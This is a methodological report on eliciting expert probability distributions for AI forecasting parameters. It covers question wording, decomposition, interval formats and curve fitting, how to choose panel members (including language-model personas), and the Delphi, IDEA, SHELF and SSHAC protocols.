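The forecaster asks the expert how many of 100 test boilers the robot would fail to repair after 1,000 hours and after 10,000 hours, rather than asking for $\beta$. If the expert says 40 and 20, then $\beta = \log(40/20)/\log(10) \approx 0.30$, and the robot would fail to repair 10 boilers after 100,000 hours.

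But the inference can magnify small errors. If she had said 25 instead of 20, $\beta$ would be about 0.20 and the robot would need roughly 890,000 hours, nearly nine times as many. The forecaster should ask for more points than the equation requires. If the expert expects 15 failures at 100,000 hours where the fitted curve gives 10, the equation doesn't describe her beliefs and the forecaster needs a different one.

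The question about failures uses a count out of 100 because Hemming and colleagues consider frequencies less ambiguous than probabilities. Questions about one-off events can't be put as frequencies. If an expert gives a 20 per cent chance, with a range of 10 to 40 per cent, that a particular company will sell a boiler robot by 2030, it is hard to say what would make the range right or wrong. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for the range, because it may push the expert to think of reasons for higher and lower values, but would put only the 20 per cent into the model. They say it is sensible to think that asking for a range improves the best estimate, but that this hasn't been tested enough.

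### How wording changed the dates for full automation

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, described full automation in two ways and gave each description to different participants. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives once it is possible to build machines that outperform people in every occupation and cost less. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, compared with 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

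The order of the two dates is odd, as well as the gap between them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, explains the later date for occupations by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the definition requires only that the machines "could be built". If reviewers read deployment into it, some respondents may have done so too.

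The answers also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone had a stated probability of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by a stated year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the raw answers for high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who gave years typically put a 50 per cent chance on its arriving within 20 years, while those who gave probabilities typically put the chance at 30 per cent within 20 years and 50 per cent only within 40.

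The unit can matter even more when probabilities are small. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5 per cent. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations into one curve, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He found that reports of the survey had used the earlier, task-based result far more often, and the combined curve at least prevents that kind of selection. But 2073 lies between two medians 69 years apart, and averaging them doesn't reveal what the respondents had in mind. The organisers of a small panel can do better by putting both wordings to the same experts, showing them any conflict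 and asking which answer they stand by.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* of October 2025 described the results as coming soon. The review of AGI forecasts, written in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey.

### Splitting a quantity into parts

A forecaster can ask an expert to estimate the boiler robot's total data requirement, or can split the estimate into parts. One part might be the hours of data needed for washing-machine repair, and another might be how many times more data boiler repair needs.

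*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by the organisation SaferAI, gives reasons for and against splitting a question into parts. A small, self-contained part is easier to think about, whereas a single broad estimate requires the expert to weigh several factors at once. Splitting also shows which part most affects the result. SaferAI estimates the number of cyberattackers separately from the number of attacks each one attempts, because AI could attract new attackers and let each attacker work faster.

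However, experts often know how a whole process tends to turn out without knowing all the ways it can happen. A forecaster who lists the routes explicitly will miss some. For example, a split based on hours of demonstrations could leave out what the robot learns in simulation. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms when they estimate the parts, so the combined figure doesn't match any coherent scenario. Each extra part also takes more of the panel's time.

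SaferAI splits a quantity until an expert could estimate each part, but stops where the choice of parts would add more error than it removes. This usually happens when there are data on the overall result but not on the mechanism. Cotra's formula for training computation is not split far enough for an expert to estimate each part, because one of its factors, the effective horizon length, still ranged over a factor of a billion.

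SaferAI's case rests on its experience of modelling cyberattacks and not on an experiment that compared split estimates with whole ones. Some arithmetic helps to show what such a comparison would turn on. Suppose an expert's whole estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The forecaster splits the quantity into three parts that multiply together, and she is typically wrong by a factor of three on each. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical error of the product is

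$$3^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 6.7.$$

But if she is too optimistic about robots in general, all three errors will point the same way, and the product will be wrong by a factor of $3^3 = 27$. Splitting a question therefore helps more when the parts require different knowledge, preferably from different people, and more still when an experiment can measure one part. If one of the three is measured exactly and the other two errors are independent, the typical error falls to a factor of 4.7.

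If there is time, the organisers can ask the expert to estimate the whole quantity first and its parts afterwards. If the total implied by the parts differs from her first estimate by a factor of fifty, she has probably left something out of one of them, and she is the best person to identify what is missing.

### Choosing the form of the answer

The most direct format is to ask experts for fixed quantiles, usually the 5, 50 and 95 per cent points. The Classical Model uses this format, and the answers go into a forecasting model with little further work. However, Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) note in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* that distributions built this way tend to be too narrow. Hemming and colleagues add that many experts find fixed quantiles difficult, particularly when they answer remotely with nobody to help.

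SHELF offers several methods, most of which avoid asking about extreme probabilities. The expert starts with a plausible range. In the quartile method, she picks a median and divides each half into two equally likely parts. In the tertile method, she divides the range into three equally likely parts. In the roulette method, she spreads chips over a row of bins. If she has 20 chips, each represents a probability of 5 per cent. Judging whether two ranges are equally likely is probably easier than finding a value with a one in twenty chance of being too low, but the tails then depend heavily on the curve the analyst fits.

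In an interval question, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. In the three-point format, the organisers choose the confidence level in advance, such as 80 per cent. In the four-step format, the expert gives the three values with no confidence level in mind, then states how sure she is that the truth lies between the limits. IDEA also has a three-step format for probabilities of single events, in which the expert gives a lowest, highest and best probability.

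*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of interval questions. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease in the first two studies (21 and 24 participants), and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates in the third. Across the three studies, 80 per cent intervals contained the truth 68.1 per cent of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

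In the second and third studies, the four-step format appeared to reduce overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-point format, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18. Those two studies had only 58 participants in total, so the true advantage could be almost nothing or very large. The paper also reports substantially less overconfidence than earlier research found, but this is weaker evidence because the earlier experts answered different questions, some of which may have been harder.

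Other experiments give some support to letting people choose their own confidence level. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people's intervals were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves. It also cites Budescu and Du (2007), who found that 90 per cent intervals were too narrow, 70 per cent intervals about right and 50 per cent intervals too wide. An expert who picks her own level may choose one she can judge better than 90 per cent. Asking for the lower and upper limits in separate questions also seems to help, but Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight.

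In IDEA and SHELF, experts also give the limits before the best guess, so that they consider extreme cases before becoming attached to one number. Mandel and colleagues tested this order in three online experiments with 550 members of the public. Everyone answered four-step questions about percentages, some giving their best guess first and others last. The order made no significant difference in eight of nine comparisons and didn't affect the calibration of the intervals. But the average error was smaller with the best guess last in all nine, typically by one or two percentage points out of about 21. Asking for the best guess last may therefore help slightly, and it takes no extra effort.

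### From one expert's interval to a distribution

Four-step answers arrive at different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert them to a common one. Hemming and colleagues stretch each side of the interval in proportion. If the expert gives a lower limit $L$, best guess $B$, upper limit $U$ and confidence $C$, the limits at a standard level $S$ are

$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

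Suppose a roboticist estimates that the boiler robot will need between 4,000 and 100,000 hours, with a best guess of 20,000, and is 70 per cent confident in the range. Scaling the range linearly to 90 per cent confidence gives an upper limit of $20{,}000 + 80{,}000 \times 90/70 \approx 122{,}900$ hours and a lower limit of $20{,}000 - 16{,}000 \times 90/70 \approx -570$ hours, which is impossible. The guide's remedy is to cut the interval off at the nearest possible value, here zero.

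The formula assumes that an interval's width grows in proportion to the confidence in it. On a bell-shaped curve, probability thins out away from the centre, so each further percentage point takes more width than the last. Going from 70 to 90 per cent on a normal curve widens the interval by a factor of 1.59, rather than the 1.29 the formula gives. Hemming and colleagues use the formula mainly to draw comparable charts for the panel's discussion, and found that fitting curves instead made little difference to the charts, but a forecasting model that depends on the tails needs a more accurate method.

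A lognormal distribution is a natural choice for hours of data. The logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve, so the quantity can't be negative and equal factors above and below the median are equally likely. To fit one here, the analyst has to make two more assumptions. As *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* points out, the four-step format doesn't define the best guess as a mean, median or mode, and doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided outside the limits. Assume that 20,000 is the median and that the remaining 30 per cent splits evenly, with 15 per cent on each side. The 85 per cent point of a standard normal curve is 1.036, and both limits are a factor of five from the median, so

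$$\mu = \ln 20{,}000 \approx 9.90, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 5}{1.036} \approx 1.55.$$

For the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles, the analyst goes 1.645 standard deviations either way:

$$20{,}000 \times e^{\pm 1.645 \times 1.55} \approx 1{,}600 \text{ and } 257{,}000 \text{ hours}.$$

The upper limit is more than twice the one from proportional stretching. Treating the best guess as the median also makes a large difference, because this curve's mode is about 1,800 hours and its mean is about 67,000. SaferAI fits a different family of curves to quantities and treats the best guess as the mode.

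These numbers fit a lognormal because the limits are equally far from the best guess on a logarithmic scale. The roboticist in the first section gave quantiles of 3,000, 20,000 and 400,000 hours, and no lognormal passes through all three. The lognormal that matches her outer values has a median of about 35,000 hours. The analyst could instead join two lognormal halves at 20,000 hours, with a $\sigma$ of 1.15 below that point and 1.82 above it.

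Adamczewski found the same problem in the AI Impacts surveys, where earlier analysts had fitted a curve with two adjustable parameters to three answers from each respondent. One respondent had given a milestone a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points. This barely changed the combined results of a large survey, but one badly fitted curve has more effect on the results of a panel of eight.

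Rescaling also adds noise to any later test of the experts. When a rescaled interval misses the true value, the expert may have been overconfident or the rescaling may have been wrong. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* discusses a Great Barrier Reef study in which 58 experts answered 13 calibration questions in the four-step format, and many gave a different confidence level for each question.

For an AI parameter that could span several orders of magnitude, a reasonable compromise is to ask in four steps, fit a curve and show it to the expert before using it. The respondents to the AI Impacts surveys never saw the curves that analysts fitted to their answers. The roboticist could see that her curve gives a one in twenty chance that the robot needs more than 257,000 hours, and even odds that it needs between 7,000 and 57,000. If either figure looks wrong, she can change it, and the analyst can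 refit the curve to quantiles she has endorsed.

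## Choosing who answers: specialists, forecasters or language models

Once the questions are ready, the forecaster has to decide whom to ask. Nobody is an expert on how much data the boiler robot would need, but several kinds of people know something relevant. Roboticists know how many hours of recordings robots needed to learn other skills. Heating engineers know how much boilers vary from house to house, which a roboticist might badly underestimate. For the research speed-up, the people with the most direct experience work at AI companies and see evidence that outsiders don't.

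Few people know both AI and the field it is entering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts thought a panel needed such people to get meaningful estimates. Such people are also hard to recruit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for SaferAI's study of how AI might help ransomware gangs, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part.

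### Does reputation predict accuracy?

A forecaster who can recruit only a few people might invite the most eminent. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether eminent experts give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, who ranged from relative novices to specialists with decades of experience. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions from their field in the four-step format, discussed the answers and answered again in private.

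The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. In each workshop, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94. Participants with higher status tended to have more years of experience, but status barely predicted accuracy. None of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive value means that higher-status participants were more accurate.

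These groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and a handful of questions gives only a noisy measure of each person's accuracy. Pooling the six post-discussion results, with more weight on the larger groups, gives a correlation of about 0.18 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly zero to 0.36). Eminence may therefore help a little, but a correlation of that size would explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

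Burgman and colleagues also found that a group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as that of its best-regarded member. However, they compared that member's answers before the discussion with the group's average after it, so some of the group's advantage may have come from the discussion rather than averaging.

Other studies have found that credentials are a weak guide to performance. Among the 76 participants in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, age, title and type of employer made no clear difference, although the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people forecast whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the research. Their accuracy was moderately related to numeracy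 but unrelated to education, publications or experience. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

Specialists may even be too hopeful about their own subject. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers gave studies at least a 75 per cent chance of reproducing in 63 per cent of forecasts within their specialty and 51 per cent of forecasts about other cancer studies. Their errors were slightly larger within their specialty, though that difference could be due to chance. Someone who has spent years on one way of training robots might likewise underestimate how much data it needs.

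These studies mostly compared trained people with other trained people, so they don't show that anyone could answer well. A forecaster could reasonably require respondents to have relevant knowledge and some skill with numbers, ignore seniority, and use calibration questions to find out who is accurate.

### Panel size and diversity

Averaging several people's answers helps because their errors partly cancel out, but errors that they share do not cancel. Suppose that $n$ experts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

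$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

experts whose errors are independent. If $\rho$ is 0.3, five experts are worth 2.3 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7 and twenty are worth 3.0. No panel, however large, is worth more than 3.3. If the forecaster can find people who think more differently, so that $\rho$ falls to 0.1, ten experts are worth 5.3. After the first ten or so members, variety therefore matters more than numbers. The 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues reviewed had between ten and eleven members on average.

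Adding less accurate members can also make a panel worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

### Company researchers, academics and superforecasters

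People inside and outside the leading AI companies often have different views on questions about AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews covered whether AI would automate AI research, and whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human help.

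Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided and more sceptical about explosive growth, and several expected major obstacles. But affiliation didn't determine their views, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and one company researcher expected gradual change.

Interviewees had several explanations for the split. Company researchers had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Some also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so the companies' views partly reflect who joins them. Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too. One PhD student said colleagues might think anyone who raised the subject was a "crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics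 feared losing funding.

The study is better evidence that the split exists than of how large it is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews didn't produce probability distributions, so nobody knows whether the two groups' estimates of a research speed-up would differ by 20 per cent or tenfold. The interviews also took place more than a year before METR estimated that AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's progress, and some academics may have changed their minds since.

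Company staff bring private data, and that advantage may grow if companies stop releasing their most capable models. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear opinion, half expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. But staff may own shares in their employer, and confidentiality may stop them from explaining their answers. If an engineer says that AI makes her team five times faster and can't say why, the rest of the panel can't examine her reasoning. Former employees may be freer to talk, but their information goes out of date. Academics can usually give their reasons in full, but they have to rely on what the companies publish.

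Superforecasters have less at stake than specialists and more practice at stating probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI and other global risks. But participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted whether superforecasters would match specialists on technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

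Fifteen of the 25 interviewees, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. A forecaster who asks for a separate speed-up estimate for each may find that optimists and sceptics disagree about only one of them.

### Simulating a panel with language models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the human panel with a language model, which can finish in minutes. Their procedure has five steps:

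1. They instruct the model to answer as five different experts, or personas. For cyberattacks, these include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each persona receives the same question and evidence and independently gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale.
3. Another copy of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to anyone.
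4. Each persona reads the summary and either revises its estimate or keeps it.
5. A formula combines the final estimates, for example by taking their mean or median.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the personas on questions with known answers, using three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For each result in turn, they hid the agent's success rate, showed the personas the other results with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. The table gives the figures for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order, with errors in percentage points.

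| Benchmark | Results hidden in turn | Correlation with truth | Average error | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models don't seem to have repeated scores from their training data. BountyBench and CyberGym were released after their training cutoffs, and when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores, GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Opus by 13.4.

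Still, the test was easier than estimating a data requirement, because the personas mostly had to place one agent among similar agents whose scores they could see. On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest off when the hidden agent had done better than every agent on the list, and forecasting AI progress requires this kind of extrapolation. The BountyBench correlation also overstates the personas' skill, because agents fix known flaws far more often than they find new ones. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79, and within a single type the personas' correlation averaged only 0.71.

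The test also used a single round, so it provides little evidence about the mediator and the revisions. The plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, so a forecaster couldn't use them as 90 per cent credible intervals.

### Comparing simulated and human experts

Murray and colleagues gave the same ransomware questions to nine human experts and to five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, the personas' estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers, the personas' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Their estimates also differed less from one another than the humans' did. The personas sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, even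 though their instructions described it as able to do everything the weaker one could.

Nobody knows the true values, so the humans may have been wrong. But the two panels disagreed on quantities, and a data requirement is a quantity.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice between people and models. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same scenario to two models. With a baseline of 10 ransomware groups, the median estimate for the most capable AI was 30 from people, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. Fritz co-wrote both papers, so the comparisons aren't fully independent.

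Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human panel's median of 120.

### How well models forecast

AI systems now roughly match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also suspected that the systems were copying the prediction-market prices they were shown. Dominus (2026) later found in *The copier line* that none of the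 benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten those prices.

The Metaculus contest used fresh human forecasts. The professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, well within what chance would produce, compared with 20 points a year earlier. But four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot.

It is less clear how much of this skill carries over to parameters. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the next task is to learn how performance declines on unusual questions, including conditional ones. The boiler questions are conditional because they are about what would happen if a laboratory ran a certain experiment. Their answers are also numbers on a continuous scale. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to its benchmark in autumn 2026, which would be a closer test.

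### Are simulated experts copies of one another?

Five personas run on one model share all their training data, so they may be little better than one expert answering five times. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both five personas and a hundred are equivalent to 1.1 independent experts.

Nobody has measured that correlation for AI parameters, but Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the answers differed in the ransomware study. In the first round, answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Close agreement in the final round is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right.

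Using models from several developers is the obvious remedy. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the disagreement between models, together with the spread in the first round, as a better guide to uncertainty than the final spread. But different models can make the same mistake. One ransomware question gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the size of a payment when a victim does pay, and the human experts read it that way. With each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The one Opus persona that read the question as intended began at $575,000, then dropped to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier.

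Human experts also share errors, since they read the same papers and talk to each other, but they do so less than language model personas, and a forecaster can choose people with different training and employers. Unlike a human panel, a panel of personas can be rerun for a few dollars. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording of the ransom question and asked it again, every persona's first estimate was within 6 per cent of $550,000.

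### Can a model judge systems like itself?

A language model that estimates the research speed-up is estimating how useful systems like itself are, which it has no obvious way to observe. Its training data ends months before anyone asks the question and may contain a lot of AI companies' publicity. Its developer has also trained it in how to talk about AI. These influences could bias several models in the same direction, in which case averaging their estimates wouldn't remove the bias.

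Company researchers also judge their own products, and few people would exclude them for that reason. Encouragingly, language models in the benchmark tests gave good estimates of the success of agents built on language models. But the personas could see dozens of comparable scores, and no such list exists for research speed-ups. Supplying recent evidence can partly make up for the models' outdated knowledge. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent.

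Favouritism is easier to check, because a forecaster could ask Claude and GPT models to estimate the same hidden benchmark scores and see whether each overrates agents built on models from its own family. Favouritism also matters less for the boiler robot, where much of the uncertainty is about pumps, pipes and cramped cupboards.

### A defensible panel

A reasonable panel for the boiler robot would have about ten people. It could include four researchers who have trained robots from demonstrations (two from companies and two from universities), two heating engineers, two specialists in how learning transfers between tasks, and two superforecasters. For the research speed-up, people who run AI experiments would replace the roboticists and heating engineers, and they should come from more than one company. A few former employees and outside evaluators would help, because they may be able to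 discuss evidence that current staff can't.

The organisers should choose people for relevant knowledge and numeracy, and publish the selection criteria, the number of people they invited and each member's financial interests. They should also report separate medians for company and non-company members. If the medians differ by a factor of five, the forecaster should run the model with each one, because a single average would hide the disagreement.

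Language models are most useful to this panel before and after the experts meet. Beforehand, the organisers can run the draft questions through models from at least three developers and check whether the models' rationales reflect different interpretations of the same question. Afterwards, they can rerun the simulated panel as new evidence arrives to judge whether to reconvene the experts. They should publish the simulated estimates next to the human ones, but keep them out of the combined distribution until the models have done well on calibration questions about quantities in the same field.

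## Running the panel under Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and SSHAC

The ten people on the boiler panel could each send in a distribution, and an analyst could combine them with no further contact. The Classical Model works much like this, with weights based on test scores. Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and SSHAC all add some exchange between the experts, so that someone who has misread a question or missed a relevant study can find out in time to revise their answer. The four methods differ in how much the experts talk to each other and in who settles the final distribution.

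### Delphi

A coordinator runs a Delphi panel in writing. Each expert answers the questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as the panel's median and spread and the main arguments for higher and lower figures. The experts compare their answers with the summary and may revise them, and the coordinator may repeat this for another round or two. Since the experts never meet, they can't defer to a famous or forceful colleague, which is the main danger of meeting in person.

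When to stop is less clear. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, report that organisers have defined consensus as anything from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. A coordinator who continues until the experts agree will probably get agreement, even if nobody has learned anything. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this by fixing the number of rounds in advance and combining the final distributions with a formula. Soares and colleagues describe a study of this kind in which three melanoma specialists gave distributions, saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and revised once.

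A written procedure can take a large panel, and Soares and colleagues suggest Delphi when an organiser wants more than ten experts so that people will accept the result. It also costs little because nobody travels. However, it takes months, and the experts can't question one another. If a roboticist writes that boilers are much like washing machines, a heating engineer can't ask her which boilers she means.

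### IDEA

IDEA adds a discussion between two rounds of private answers. In the guide by Hemming and colleagues, a coordinator recruits the experts and keeps the timetable, a facilitator leads the discussion, an analyst processes the estimates, and a "problem owner" needs the answer. One person can fill several of these roles.

The team first explains the questions at a meeting, often by telephone. From then until the discussion, the experts may consult any source and any person except each other. They have about two weeks to send in their first answers, and the coordinator allows another week or two for latecomers. The analyst asks about apparent mistakes, such as an answer in tonnes instead of kilograms, and charts each expert's interval under a codename.

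The facilitator then picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure so high or so low. Suppose one panellist expects the boiler robot to need 5,000 hours of recordings and another expects 80,000. They may discover that one pictured a new boiler with the pump at the front and the other pictured a 20-year-old boiler in a cupboard. The discussion is meant to expose misreadings and share evidence, but the panellists don't have to agree. Everyone then answers again in private, which protects people who remain unconvinced from pressure to agree, and the analyst combines the second answers with a formula.

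Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, although they cite evidence that groups improve little beyond 6 to 12. Hanea and colleagues say the usual advice is 4 to 10, because larger groups are hard to manage in a discussion, plus a few spares in case people drop out. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, depending on how well the organisers have defined the questions. The elicitation takes two to six weeks for up to 20 or 30 questions. A workshop costs more than email but holds the experts' attention better. By email, busy experts may join late and leave disagreements unresolved.

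### SHELF

A SHELF panel also begins with private judgments, but it ends with one distribution that the group agrees on. Hicks, Colson and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling*. The facilitator gives all the experts the same background material and trains them together on unrelated questions, such as how many medals a country will win. Each expert then privately gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles for the target quantity. The facilitator shows the group these answers and asks the experts to explain them, while an assistant takes notes and runs the curve-fitting software.

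The facilitator asks the experts what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they can agree on an answer while still holding different views. Suppose three experts gave medians of 8,000, 20,000 and 90,000 hours, and the third is still sure that the robot won't be able to handle old boilers. She can accept that an observer would find her argument plausible but not decisive. The group might then agree on a median of 20,000 hours, with a long upper tail that reflects her view. Averaging the three medians would have given hers the same weight whether her argument was good or bad.

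The training guards against people misstating their own uncertainty. Most experts are unfamiliar with medians and quartiles, so O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, offers an online course they can take beforehand. A group trying to agree on a distribution may settle on one that is too narrow. Soares and colleagues think the impartial observer helps to prevent this, but only if the facilitator is experienced. SHELF's developers, however, say that an untrained facilitator who follows their documents carefully should manage competently. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measured how much the facilitator matters. For a subject as contentious as AI research speed-ups, it seems wise to pay for an experienced facilitator.

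The SHELF software is free, and its developers say the method needs only trivial changes to work with a single expert. The main costs are the facilitator and the workshop. A one-day meeting of eight experts takes eight expert-days, excluding travel, and each question takes longer than under IDEA because the group has to agree on an answer. Gosling (2018) notes that later versions also support experts in different places.

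### SSHAC

SSHAC grew out of a dispute over two studies that reached different results for earthquake hazard at the same American nuclear plants. It is meant to stop one group of experts from presenting its own views as those of the whole field. The final distribution should show what NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) calls the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of opinion around it and the outer limits of what a competent specialist could defend.

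The procedure separates people who argue for a view from people who judge it. For the research speed-up, the roles might look like this:

- A proponent argues for one model. One proponent might argue that scarce compute will hold research back, and another that AI labour can replace most of it.
- A resource expert supplies data without taking sides, such as the results of a productivity trial.
- Evaluators question the proponents and resource experts, decide which models are defensible, and build a distribution that gives each of these a weight.
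- Reviewers follow the project from the start and check that the evaluators have considered the relevant evidence and justified their choices.

An evaluator may argue for her own model during part of a workshop, as long as everyone knows she has changed roles and she can return to being impartial. The NRC says that some people who did this later recommended against using their own models.

There are four levels of effort.

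| Level | Evaluators | Reviewers | How evaluators consult other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | About two | Little or no contact |
| 2 | A small team | Two or more | One at a time, by phone, email or meeting |
| 3 | Five or more per team | About four to seven | At workshops |
| 4 | Five to ten individuals, or four to six small teams, per panel | Four to seven | At workshops |

SSHAC Levels 3 and 4 include at least three workshops, covering the available data, the competing models and the evaluators' draft. At Level 3, one team of evaluators agrees on a single distribution. At Level 4, several evaluators or teams each build one, and a technical facilitator integrator combines them, usually with equal weights. Using several evaluators or teams helps address whether a different Level 3 team would have reached the same result.

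The higher SSHAC levels require many people and a lot of time. The US Geological Survey (USGS) describes a Level 4 earthquake study for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain that lasted four years. It had six teams of three experts on earthquake sources and seven individual experts on ground motion, for a total of 25 evaluators, not counting other participants. The NRC regards Levels 3 and 4 as giving regulators equal assurance, which makes Level 4 hard to justify for most purposes.

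Much smaller exercises can apply some of the same discipline. In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) applied related NRC guidance to a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop with six experts, and consulted two more by email. They had no budget for continuous review, and they collected practical knowledge rather than probabilities, on how to estimate the time nuclear operators take to respond. The workshop is a useful model for gathering evidence before an elicitation, but it doesn't show that a short meeting can produce good distributions.

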